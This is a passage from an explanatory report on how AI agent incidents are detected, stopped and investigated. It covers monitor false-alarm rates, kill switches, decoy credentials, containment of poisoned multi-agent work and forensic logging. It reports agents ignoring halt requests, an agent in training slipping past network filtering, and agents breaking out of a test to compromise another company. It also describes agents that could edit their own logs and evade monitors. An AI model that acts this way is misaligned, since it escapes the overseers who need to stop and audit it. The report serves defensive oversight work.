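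Wang and Wei measured false alarms in a driving simulator, where the driver combined neural networks with hand-written control logic and did not use a language model. On safe drives, the false alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The 0.3 threshold gave 15.84 seconds of warning in one scenario but only 0.01 seconds in another.

The researchers learned each model from only 30 runs. They would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that a household estimate was within 0.1 of the true value. Even that guarantee assumes that the expert chose the right facts, because a hazard missing from the states can't affect the estimate.

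### What the detectors have been tested on

| | Input | Learns from | Time per check | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | Task, reasoning, tool calls and results | Good runs and copies with planted faults | No figure | Planted faults |
| Trajectory Guard | Task and list of steps | Good plans | 32 ms | Faults made by GPT-5; logs of attacks and failures |
| TraceAegis | Tool calls and results from a gateway | Normal runs of the same agent | No figure | Constructed anomalies; attacks by a company's own testers |
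| ProbGuard | Chosen facts about the environment | 30 runs per task or scenario | Under 50 ms for household agents, about 100 ms for driving | Simulators |

Trajectory Guard comes closest to having been tested on real failures. It flagged 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of breakdowns in systems where several agents work together, and 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark. Neither set contained normal runs, so Advani could not measure false alarms on them. A detector that flagged everything would score 100%, so the perfect scores of two of the language model judges on Who&When may not mean much.

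TraceAegis also came closer to real use, in a test on a production agent that searches for software vulnerabilities. Testers at a technology company attacked the agent in a sandbox, and TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 anomalies they introduced into the agent's sequence of calls. TrajAD and ProbGuard have no results on real failures. This weakness is common in the field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) rated 85 papers on agent security for quality, and the lowest average mark, 2.9 out of 5, was for real-world applicability.

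Artificial faults can also be too easy to find. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, ranking runs by step count alone had a 0.72 chance of placing a failed run above a successful one, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Always choosing the last step located the labelled fault 67% to 96% of the time. GPT-5 made Trajectory Guard's faulty plans by inserting one to three extra steps, and TrajAD's wasteful runs are longer by design, so some of each detector's success may come from length. Neither paper compares its detector with a rule that only counts steps.

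Naagarajan and Streif got better results using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They measured how far these were from their usual values in successful runs, which raised the figure from 0.72 to 0.79, but it was only 0.62 for failures that produced no tool error. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models generally lack.

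Testing a detector on live traffic is slow because incidents are rare. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports on a monitor that ran in a working agent system for 12 days and raised no alarms. This suggests that its false alarms are rare, but its precision cannot be calculated without any alarms.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose one step in 1,000 causes an incident, and a detector catches 90% of incidents and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps. Over 100,000 steps, it catches 90 of the 100 incidents but also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 safe steps. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

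Catching every incident would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 9%. The false alarm rate matters more, and it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real. Security teams have known about this effect for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it for intrusion detection, and cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

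When about half of the runs are anomalous, as in these tests, F1 scores do not show how many alarms would be false if anomalies were rare. Trajectory Guard's precision and recall on its synthetic tests imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of good plans. At that rate, if only one plan in 1,000 were faulty, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Some other monitors have higher false alarm rates. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites formal monitors that raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless recorded runs.

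A detector like this can still help people decide what to review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested one on runs in which agents wrongly reported success. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of all runs, it caught 72% of the false reports, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The strongest language model judge caught 13% when flagging the same share of runs. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false report, which makes the task much easier than finding one incident in 1,000 runs.

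### When an alarm triggers a repair

A false alarm takes a human reviewer a few minutes, but one that triggers an automatic repair changes the environment. If an AIR-style rule mistakes a file the user wanted for a stray copy of a secret, the agent deletes the file and abandons the task, so the repair itself causes an incident.

In the example above, the system would carry out about eleven unnecessary repairs for every necessary one. Automatic repair would be worthwhile only if the average necessary repair prevented more than eleven times as much harm as the average unnecessary one caused. Switching off a television probably meets that standard, but deleting files or restoring a database from an old backup may not.

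AIR's triggers limit each check to tools that could have caused the harm in question. Incidents should be more common among the steps it examines, which can make an alarm more likely to be correct.

A system can also require a second piece of evidence before it repairs anything. Suppose a second detector also catches 90% of incidents and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. About 81 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so 89% would be real. But the system would miss 19 incidents in 100 instead of 10.

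It is hard to find two checks whose mistakes are unrelated. Two language models that read the same misleading trajectory may well make the same error. A trajectory monitor and a direct query to the receiving system have less in common, so their agreement is better evidence. While the second check runs, the response system can act on the first alarm with a reversible step, such as pausing the agent. Ghifiardi recommends reversible, narrowly targeted responses even when an agent uses a decoy credential, since a legitimate agent may have taken it.

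## Stopping an agent and cutting off its access

An agent's model may run on one company's servers and its harness on another's, while its tools change things that belong to a third. A stop order usually reaches only one of these systems, and the others can carry on. For *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained involved no stop. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked anyone with the authority to order it.

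The ways of stopping an agent differ in what they depend on and in what they leave running.

| Way of stopping | What it depends on | What can continue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent | The model notices the request and obeys it | The whole run, if the model ignores the request |
| Cancel the run in the harness | The harness controls every tool call | Calls already under way and programs the agent has started |
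| Cut off the model's output | Every request to the model passes a checkpoint | The harness, its scripts and any call already issued |
| Revoke credentials | Somebody knows what access the agent has | The agent itself, and its access to other services |
| Isolate the machine or network | The defender controls the place where the agent works | Local programs, and jobs the agent has left on other machines |

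None of these reverses an action that the agent has already completed.

### Asking the agent to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured how often agents obey a request from a server. The server sends the request as a line of text in a standard format, called the Recuse Signal, through a channel it already uses, such as a login banner. A "deny" message asks an agent not to begin, and a "halt" message asks a working agent to stop. Agents can ignore it, just as crawlers can ignore robots.txt, the file in which a website asks them to keep out.

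In the halt experiment, agents running GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini logged in to a server, checked its disk, memory and load, and then wrote a summary. After an agent's first or second command, the test software delivered a halt, either at the end of the command's output or as a message in the conversation. Each placement had 20 trials, and none of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. No agent mentioned the halt when it was in the command output, while all 20 mentioned it when it was in the conversation, though usually after finishing the work.

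Both models date from 2024, and others behave differently. When the halt appeared in the command output on the same server, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. In another test, which used simulated tools, Gemini stopped every time, but the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 trials.

A model's response to a "deny" message doesn't reliably predict its response to a halt. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 "deny" trials and Gemini in only 11, but Gemini stopped more often than GPT-4o-mini once a task was under way. An operator who wanted to rely on requests would have to test each model in both situations, and probably again after each upgrade.

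The OpenAI models may have been right to ignore the halt in the command output. Defences against prompt injection train a model to treat tool output as information rather than orders, and a halt there looks much like an injected instruction. The agents that read the halt in the conversation and carried on were less justified.

Munirathinam's fix moves the decision to stop from the model to a small program in the harness. The program scans every tool result for the halt line and, when it finds one, ends the loop before the model gets another turn. Across six models, it stopped all 120 runs in which a halt arrived and never triggered in 60 runs without one. When Munirathinam relied on the agents to stop themselves on the same task, they did so in 28 of 120 runs. The paper acknowledges that the design almost guarantees a perfect score. The result is still useful because it shows that the program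 worked with the way six real models call tools, including when they issue several calls at once.

### Cancelling the run in the harness

Ending the loop leaves open what happens to the tool calls already in progress. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six open-source agent frameworks, the kits from which developers build a harness. People who use these functions reasonably expect four things:

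1. While a run waits for approval, none of the actions under its control takes effect.
2. An action that a person rejects never happens.
3. When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
4. After the framework reports a cancellation or a timeout, nothing more happens.

For each test, Khan built the smallest possible workflow from ordinary functions, with no language model, so that only the framework could cause a failure. Each tool wrote to a log at the point where its action would become irreversible. Khan defined violations in advance, so every test had a yes-or-no answer. None of the six frameworks did everything its functions implied.

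The approval failure was the most widespread. Five frameworks can pause before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. The sixth framework, CrewAI, only offers review after an action, so it had no pause to test.

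The other results varied more. When a paused run resumed, both versions of LangGraph repeated work from before the pause, so one action could happen twice, while three other frameworks kept the completed work. Tools running in a separate thread could finish after the framework had reported a cancellation. One framework correctly rejected a time limit on a tool that it couldn't cancel. Another kept the caller waiting past the deadline while the action went through, and others reported a timeout but let the action complete afterwards.

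AIR, which runs on the OpenAI Agents SDK, could have the same approval gap if it used the SDK's function to pass uncertain cases to a person.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often models plan parallel actions. Khan found that models produced the relevant kind of plan at rates of up to 14%, depending on the model and the task. When live models drove unmodified frameworks, an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, and this happened every time the model produced that kind of plan. On the simulated customer-service tasks of τ-bench, however, the models made their changes one at a time and the problem never occurred, so a developer who tested only on tasks like these would conclude that the approval function worked. Khan also found 13 publicly reported incidents that corroborate the resume and cancellation failures.

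The proposed repair, SoundGate, is a program outside the framework that every action has to pass through. It holds actions until the person decides, discards the rejected ones, recognises repeats and refuses anything further from a cancelled run. It blocked every violation that Khan had measured on all six frameworks. On τ-bench it refused no legitimate change and added about a millisecond to each.

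These results depend on tools being able to change things only through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. The operating system's kernel can enforce this for network traffic, but shared files and communication between local programs need separate restrictions. Khan also proved properties of a mathematical model of the gate's core and found no differences between the model and the running code over 12 million operations. That is good evidence about the gate, but it can't show that a particular company has routed every tool through it.

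### Cutting off the model's output

An agent whose model produces no more text can't plan another step. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that uses this to stop jobs across the company's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, and the job's code obtains an ID from Control Room. If the model will act as an agent, the job also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough to run.
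2. The job attaches this ID to every request for model output. The request goes to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system or a member of staff sends its ID to Control Room, and the engines refuse all its later requests.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own job code and change it constantly, while the engines are few and handle requests uniformly. SoundGate is based on the same reasoning and also puts the control at a point that the surrounding code can't easily bypass.

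OpenAI says output should halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache, which avoids a fresh check for each of a very large number of requests, and the company wants to reduce the delay to zero. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. A 35-second delay would also have been too long to stop the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

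In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot despite OpenAI's network filtering. According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d'IA*, staff received an alert within 15 minutes but took two and a half hours to end the run. Control Room can shorten the time spent carrying out a stop, but not the time spent deciding on one. For serious cases, OpenAI therefore lets the monitor, another model, halt a run without waiting for a person.

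The job's code may keep running after the job loses permission, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. For example, if the agent has already launched a script that deletes old files, the script can finish without the model. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests of the system, or figures on how often it has used the system and how many false alarms have led to a stop. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT or OpenAI's public API, which have separate shutdown mechanisms.

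Companies that use agents can't put a check inside somebody else's inference engine, but they can control the route to it. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, launched its AI Kill Switch the same month. In its press release, CrowdStrike promises that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from relaunching and cut off its access to the company network. It says termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server where the agent runs.

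EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that, at launch, the kill switch could block access to models through an AI gateway, software that a company's requests to outside models pass through. Controls for endpoints, cloud services, identities, applications and browsers were still in development. Until they arrive, the switch has much the same limit as Control Room, and it would not stop an agent that reaches its model by a route outside the gateway.

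TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several rival products, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. Entra is Microsoft's service for managing identities and sign-ins, so a block there would limit what an agent can log in to, but the agent's program could keep running. Straiker's product can suspend an agent or withdraw its access to particular tools and data. Trust3 AI's product can act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a threshold, so a detector's false alarms would directly stop agents.

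Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch targets rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. He has a competing business to promote, but OpenAI's two and a half hours in September support his point about timing.

### Revoking credentials and isolating machines

A service that has no control over an agent can still protect itself by refusing the agent's requests. In Ghifiardi's decoy experiments, a gateway in front of the records service blocked any agent that used the planted key. The block covered the agent and not just the key, so the agent's requests failed even if it also held a valid credential.

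In one engagement in November 2026, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent had access to the service. Three of the attackers used the decoy key, and the gateway revoked their access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after it served them the bait. It then denied all 58 of their later requests, including attempts to reuse the key minutes later. The other two attackers and the legitimate agent kept their access.

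Most of those seconds passed before the agents tried the key, because the gateway revoked each agent's access when it first used the key. A separate cloud test gives a better idea of the system's speed. The gateway refused an attacker's request for the records no more than 303 milliseconds after the attacker began logging in to a decoy server, though this was timed only once. After the revocation, all 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded.

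In the November engagement, all 90 attempts to export the records used an address that didn't exist, so they would have failed even without the revocations. In the controlled experiment, closing the leak that exposed the real key reduced successful exports from 20 of 20 to none. Adding the decoy could not reduce them further, but it did identify which client to cut off.

The decoy could also identify the wrong client. A legitimate agent fell for it in another engagement, although the legitimate agent in the engagement with the three revocations saw the decoy and left it alone. The gateway's blocks expire after 15 minutes, which limits the harm from such a mistake. But a real attacker would also regain access then, unless somebody had acted in the meantime or the attacker set off another alarm.

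Revoking an agent's access doesn't stop it from running. It can retry, look for another credential or turn to a different service, and Ghifiardi's agents kept sending requests. Perez describes a much larger case from July 2026, in which some 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, OpenAI could have halted the agents but didn't know they were responsible, while Hugging Face could only block access to its own systems.

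Isolating the machine or its network connection covers all of an agent's credentials, including any nobody knew about. At PocketOS, this would have stopped further misuse of the stray token, which no one would have thought to revoke, provided the agent had not copied it elsewhere. But isolation also cuts off everything else on the machine, and it doesn't stop work the agent has handed to other systems, such as a scheduled job in the cloud. The connection also has to be fully closed. OpenAI's filtering was supposed to restrict the September agent, and the company had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

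### Containment among several agents

When agents work together, the cause of an incident can remain after the agent that first showed signs of it is stopped. For example, one agent reads a poisoned document and passes on a summary, a second relies on the summary, and a third saves the conclusion in shared memory. Stopping the first agent leaves the false conclusion in place, but stopping all three discards their good work along with the bad.

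Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, try to remove only the contamination. Their system represents the collaboration as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is one agent in one round of work. Arrows connect an agent's successive rounds, and they also connect a message's sender to the agent that used it in the next round. PropGuard then works in four stages:

1. **Score.** A small neural network reads only the agents' responses, which is cheap, and gives each point a risk score between 0 and 1.
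2. **Trace.** Starting from the riskiest points, a language model called the inspector explores the graph one neighbour at a time. It sees the full record for each point, with the messages received, the memory contents and the tool results, and decides whether to add another point or stop.
3. **Diagnose.** PropGuard judges which of the collected points are harmful and whether the trouble entered through a message, a tool, a memory or the agent's own reasoning. A harmful point with no harmful point leading to it counts as a source.
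4. **Clean and replay.** The repair depends on the source. PropGuard may suppress an instruction, clean a memory entry, or regenerate a tool's output or an agent's response. The agents affected later then redo their work in the original order from the corrected material.

The inspector learned to trace contamination through reinforcement learning on simulated attacks whose exact spread the researchers knew. Training rewarded it for matching the true set of contaminated points and applied a small penalty for each point it added, to keep it from selecting every point in the graph.

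When agents were arranged in a chain or a tree with no defence, attacks succeeded 23% to 52% of the time, depending on the kind of attack. PropGuard reduced this to 6% to 18%, the lowest rate of any method in each of these comparisons. When instructions were injected into a chain answering common-sense questions, the success rate was 16.0% with PropGuard and 26.7% with the next best defence. The gap was smaller for attacks through tools, where the rate in the chain was 6.3% with PropGuard and 10.0% with a simpler method called AgentSafe.

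In most of these tests, agents answered questions, so redoing a step only took extra time. If an affected agent had sent an email or issued a refund, replaying its work could repeat the action, the same fault Khan found when LangGraph resumed a run. To replay work safely, a deployment with real tools would need a way to recognize repeated actions, as SoundGate does. It would also have to pause the agents while it traced the contamination, or the graph would keep growing.

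### Stop orders from strangers

Anyone can press the stop button beside an escalator. Perez uses it as his simplest example because the hazard is visible and stopping is generally safe, though an unnecessary stop can still injure riders. An agent is a harder case because halting it halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy complete, which a competitor or vandal might want. A system that obeys stop orders therefore has to establish who sent them.

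The Recuse Signal carries an ID for matching log entries, but nothing that proves who wrote it, and Munirathinam says a malicious server could send one to manipulate an agent. The program that enforces the halt makes this weakness more serious, because it ends the run whenever the signal appears in a tool result, whoever put it there. The 60 runs without a false stop used harmless output and didn't include imitation signals. A stop order should reach the harness through a separate channel that can't carry ordinary tool output.

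When the choice to stop is left to the model, different models may choose differently. In another of Munirathinam's experiments, the agent's instructions stated that the server's owner had authorised the task, while a banner on the server told automated agents to leave. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its two. The paper calls the first response arguably correct for an authorised operator and the second desirable as protection against false claims of authority. The authorisation and the banner both reached the models as text, and the models could not verify either.

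Ghifiardi's gateway verifies its orders. The system accepts an alert only from the known address of the decoy server, then signs the resulting order with a secret key created for that run. The signature is a code calculated from the order and the key, so somebody without the key can't produce a valid one or alter the order unnoticed. The gateway also rejects orders more than 30 seconds old and any it has already carried out, since an attacker could otherwise record a genuine order and resend it. In the cloud test, it refused a forged alert, an order with an invalid signature and a repeated order.

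A valid signature shows where an order came from, but the order can still be a mistake, as it was for the legitimate agent that took the bait. Khan leaves the company using SoundGate to verify that a recorded approval decision came from its operator. CrowdStrike's switch requires an authorised administrator and logs every action, so a wrongful stop can at least be traced.

Someone who can't forge a stop order may still be able to stop agents by breaking the system that issues permissions. Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, the inference engines reject every request from the research jobs it covers. Clubic reports that this happens even if the cause is sabotage. For a research laboratory, never running agents without a way to stop them is probably worth the lost computing time. A hospital that relied on agents to route urgent messages would need another way to deliver them before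 making the same choice.

Even a genuine order can stop far more than its sender asked for if the controls are too coarse. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, then restored access in stages over the following weeks. The law offers little guidance on such cases. Perez surveyed 40 governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may restart.

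## Preserving evidence and finding the cause

Once an agent has stopped, investigators have to work out what it did and why. The records they need are spread across the agent's machine, the company that runs the model and the services the agent changed. Some of these records disappear within days, and repairs can accidentally destroy others.

### What an agent leaves on its machine

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, edit files, send email and control a browser. The researchers installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time and saved a full disk image after each. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created, changed or deleted,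 and read the source code to find out what the files meant.

Nearly all the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory.

| Record | What it can establish | Where OpenClaw keeps it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | What the user asked for and what the agent did | A transcript file for each session | Omits the full context sent to the model |
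| Memory | What the agent had stored about its user and earlier work | Text files and a search database | The files keep changing after the incident |
| Configuration and model version | What the agent could do and which model ran it | A settings file, its older backups and an index of sessions | Backups give only approximate dates |
| Credentials | Which accounts and services it was set up to use | The settings file and separate credential files | Omits keys the agent found elsewhere |
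| Scheduled and delegated work | Actions that no user requested at the time | Job definitions, run logs and a register of subagents | The register can drop an entry within an hour |
| Runtime logs | Timing, and which tools the model was offered | A temporary folder outside the main one | OpenClaw deletes files older than 24 hours |

OpenClaw's session transcripts are the most useful of these. Each tool call has an identifier and a list of arguments, and its result has the same identifier, the output, the time and an error flag. An investigator can often trace a user's message through the model's reasoning to a command and its effect. If the user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so the file still exists.

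A transcript contains more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw sends the user only the final answer, without the reasoning or the details of tool calls. The difference matters when people dispute whether the user knew what the agent was doing and could have objected.

Other agent software may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their inventory with an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for groups of agents. That study recovered no structured records of tool calls. AutoGen had dropped its runtime logging, and the investigators, who used traditional disk, memory and network methods, did not include reasoning or tool records among the kinds of evidence they looked for.

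### What the records leave out

OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs when it starts. If an owner notices damage after two days and restarts the assistant to check whether it is working properly, the restart deletes the logs from the day of the incident.

Those logs can list the tools available to the model at the start of a run, which OpenClaw doesn't reliably record anywhere else. They can also expose tampering, because a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. The agent itself could have done this, since an assistant that runs shell commands outside a sandbox can usually change its own files.

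The biggest gap in the evidence is the context window, the text the model received when it chose an action. OpenClaw assembles this text from standing instructions, memory files and the conversation, sends it to the model and doesn't keep a copy. Investigators can recover parts of it from the transcript, which includes the contents of a memory file whenever the agent read or rewrote one, but they can't recover changes the user made in a text editor. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces earlier conversation with a summary, so an instruction that is still in the transcript may not have been in the context when the model acted. An investigator who suspects a prompt injection may therefore find the planted text on the disk but be unable to show that the model read it before acting.

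Logs from the services an agent used can fill some of these gaps. TechRadar's opinion piece recommends keeping such logs out of the agent's reach and checking the agent's own account against them.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the incident

With ordinary software, an investigator can often reproduce a fault by repeating the same input. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every variable they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. When they asked for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it reviews periodically. An investigator who looked only for scheduled jobs could miss the reminder.

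The paper identifies three reasons for the variation between runs. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different plans. The context also differs slightly as memory and workspace files change, and outside services return different answers at different times. The variation affected the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools and the memories it wrote. Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts were the same in every run, which makes them a more reliable starting point for an investigation.

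A rerun that shows no problem is weak evidence that the agent was not at fault. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 50, an investigator who reruns it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Reasoning that an agent recorded before acting is more useful than an explanation requested afterwards, such as the one Crane got from the PocketOS agent, because the later explanation may be only a plausible story built from the transcript. But even the earlier reasoning is incomplete. OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider returns, and Claude's and Gemini's providers return a summary and withhold or encrypt the full reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and helpful, but they also cite tests, some by the providers, in which reasoning models frequently failed to mention cues that had shaped their answers.

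Investigators can use an agent's reasoning to decide where to look. If the agent calls a volume a staging volume, for example, the investigator can check whether anything earlier in the transcript identified it as one.

### Testing a cause by replay

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test causes in systems where several agents work together. It assumes that "the record is produced by the suspects", so agents may write misleading explanations and part of the logging system may be compromised.

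HANSARD records an event when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates work. The recording programs run outside the agents' control and number every entry. A hash, a short code computed from the contents, links each entry to the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. A jump in the numbering, such as from 61 to 63, shows that an entry is missing, but an action on a channel that HANSARD doesn't record would leave no gap.

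For replay, HANSARD saves the model version, the settings that control its random choices and every response from a tool. The agents then run again against those saved responses instead of the real services, so a replayed refund doesn't pay anyone twice. Where an exact repeat is impossible, investigators run the replay many times. They then remove one agent, or one event, and measure how much less often the harm occurs:

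effect of X = P(harm) − P(harm with X removed)

If the harm occurs in every ordinary replay and in 30% of those without agent X, the effect of X is 0.7.

This comparison can miss a cause when one agent would have stepped in for another. Suppose agent A deletes a database, and agent B would have deleted it if A hadn't. Removing A makes no difference, so A's measured effect is zero even though A deleted the database. HANSARD therefore allows investigators to hold B to what it did in the real incident, which was nothing, and then remove A again. The database now survives, so A counts as a cause. Because the replays vary, HANSARD also requires the lower end of the effect's 95% confidence interval to exceed a stated threshold.

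Another measure compares removing the whole group with removing its members one at a time:

ρ = (effect of removing everyone − sum of the individual effects) ÷ effect of removing everyone

For A and B, removing both saves the database but removing either alone does not, so ρ is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1. In a chain of three agents where all three are necessary for the harm, each individual effect is 1 and ρ is (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. A value near 1 means no single agent was decisive. Sardianos and colleagues worry that an attacker could spread a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that nobody could blame any one of them. They call this attribution laundering, and a high ρ would make it detectable.

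HANSARD is a reference architecture that would be demanding to run. A company that rents its model from a provider can save the tool responses, but it can't stop the provider from retiring the model. After that, a replay would test how a different model would have behaved.

### Repairs that destroy evidence

Two of AIR's example repairs delete possible evidence. One deletes the copied list of user accounts, whose timestamps and permissions could have shown when the copy appeared and who could read it. The other deletes the phishing email, including its link and the technical headers that trace its route. A security team would want the headers and link so it could find other recipients and block the site. AIR's trajectory would still contain the copying command and the screenshot of the email, but these are much less useful as evidence than the originals.

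Deletion also makes a false alarm harder to recognise. If the agent wrongly flags a file and deletes the only copy, nobody can open the file to check.

A safer order is:

1. **Snapshot.** Save the trajectory, the context sent to the model and the affected files or messages, with their timestamps, somewhere the agent can't change them.
2. **Contain.** Stop the harm with steps that can be reversed, such as moving the copied file to a locked folder or the email to quarantine.
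3. **Investigate.** Compare the agent's records with logs from the services it used, and look for other effects of the same cause.
4. **Repair.** Restore the affected systems, and delete the quarantined material once nobody needs it.

This would fit AIR with little change. Its check runs after one tool call finishes and before the agent plans another, so the harness could take a snapshot then, before giving the agent the repair instructions. A minor incident with an obvious cause, such as coffee on a television, doesn't need a human investigation before the agent switches off the power.

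When harm is still spreading, responders can't wait for a complete disk image before containing it. They can instead save only the evidence that the containment step would destroy, and choose a step that destroys little. For example, disconnecting a machine from the network leaves its working memory intact, while switching it off erases that memory.

Snapshots can create privacy risks, since a snapshot of a leaked customer list is another copy of the list. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their privacy duties and deletion schedules before an incident happens.

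### The ten official practices

The voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October also pair evidence with shutdown. They follow an incident through five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls on agents. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test the monitors and secure them against interference. |
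| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down the unwanted activity and limit its effects. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information with the public. |

The agencies tell operators to design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also distrust the input to monitors that are themselves models, because the agent's output could contain text written to manipulate them.

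National Law Review lists what operators should preserve to the extent an investigation needs it: the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), intermediate checkpoints, the environment the agent worked in, sandbox and network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the controls rejected. Training keeps changing the weights, so the exact model that caused an incident may survive only as a saved checkpoint. Rejected calls show what the agent tried before it found something that worked. The agencies also want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are complete enough to reconstruct the trajectory. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps should come from a different family from the one under investigation, presumably because related models may share blind spots.

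**Shutdown.** According to The Vanguard USA, operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. An agent would then be stopped when nobody could see what it was doing, even if it had done nothing visibly wrong. The response practices also call for automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and checking whether those agents took part. Operators should then revoke any credentials the agent obtained, rebuild compromised environments and close any routes it could use to return, such as backdoors in code or hidden communication channels.

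Before restarting agents, operators should rebuild from verified versions of the weights, harness code and tool settings, and patch or report the vulnerabilities the agent exploited. They should also confirm that monitors, logging, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

One suggested check is to replay the recorded incident and see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Unlike a rerun, this doesn't depend on the agent making the same choices again, because the monitor reads a fixed recording. But a monitor that catches the recorded incident may still miss a variation on it.

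If the incident happened during training, the recovery can alter the model. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the conduct that led to the incident nor makes such conduct harder to detect later. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to avoid the monitor, and Sardianos and colleagues cite evidence that training against a monitor makes a model's behaviour harder to monitor.

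The practices are not legal guidance, though National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

They also assume that an operator can collect evidence that many companies don't yet have. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the government to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's 2026 slides for NIST's May workshop). NIST Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop, identifies gaps in that doctrine. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted records of the model's reasoning and execution alongside ordinary network logs, better ways to preserve evidence, common formats for incident reports and a way to trace work from one agent to the next. They also wanted detailed inventories of deployed models, data sources, identities and outside suppliers, and contracts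 that state when a vendor has to report an incident.

NIST may add some of this to SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. According to MeriTalk, the work could cover changes to a model over its life, the origin of data and forensic evidence. Records of an agent's reasoning would help investigators, within the limits Gruber and Hilgert found.

### The Hugging Face breach

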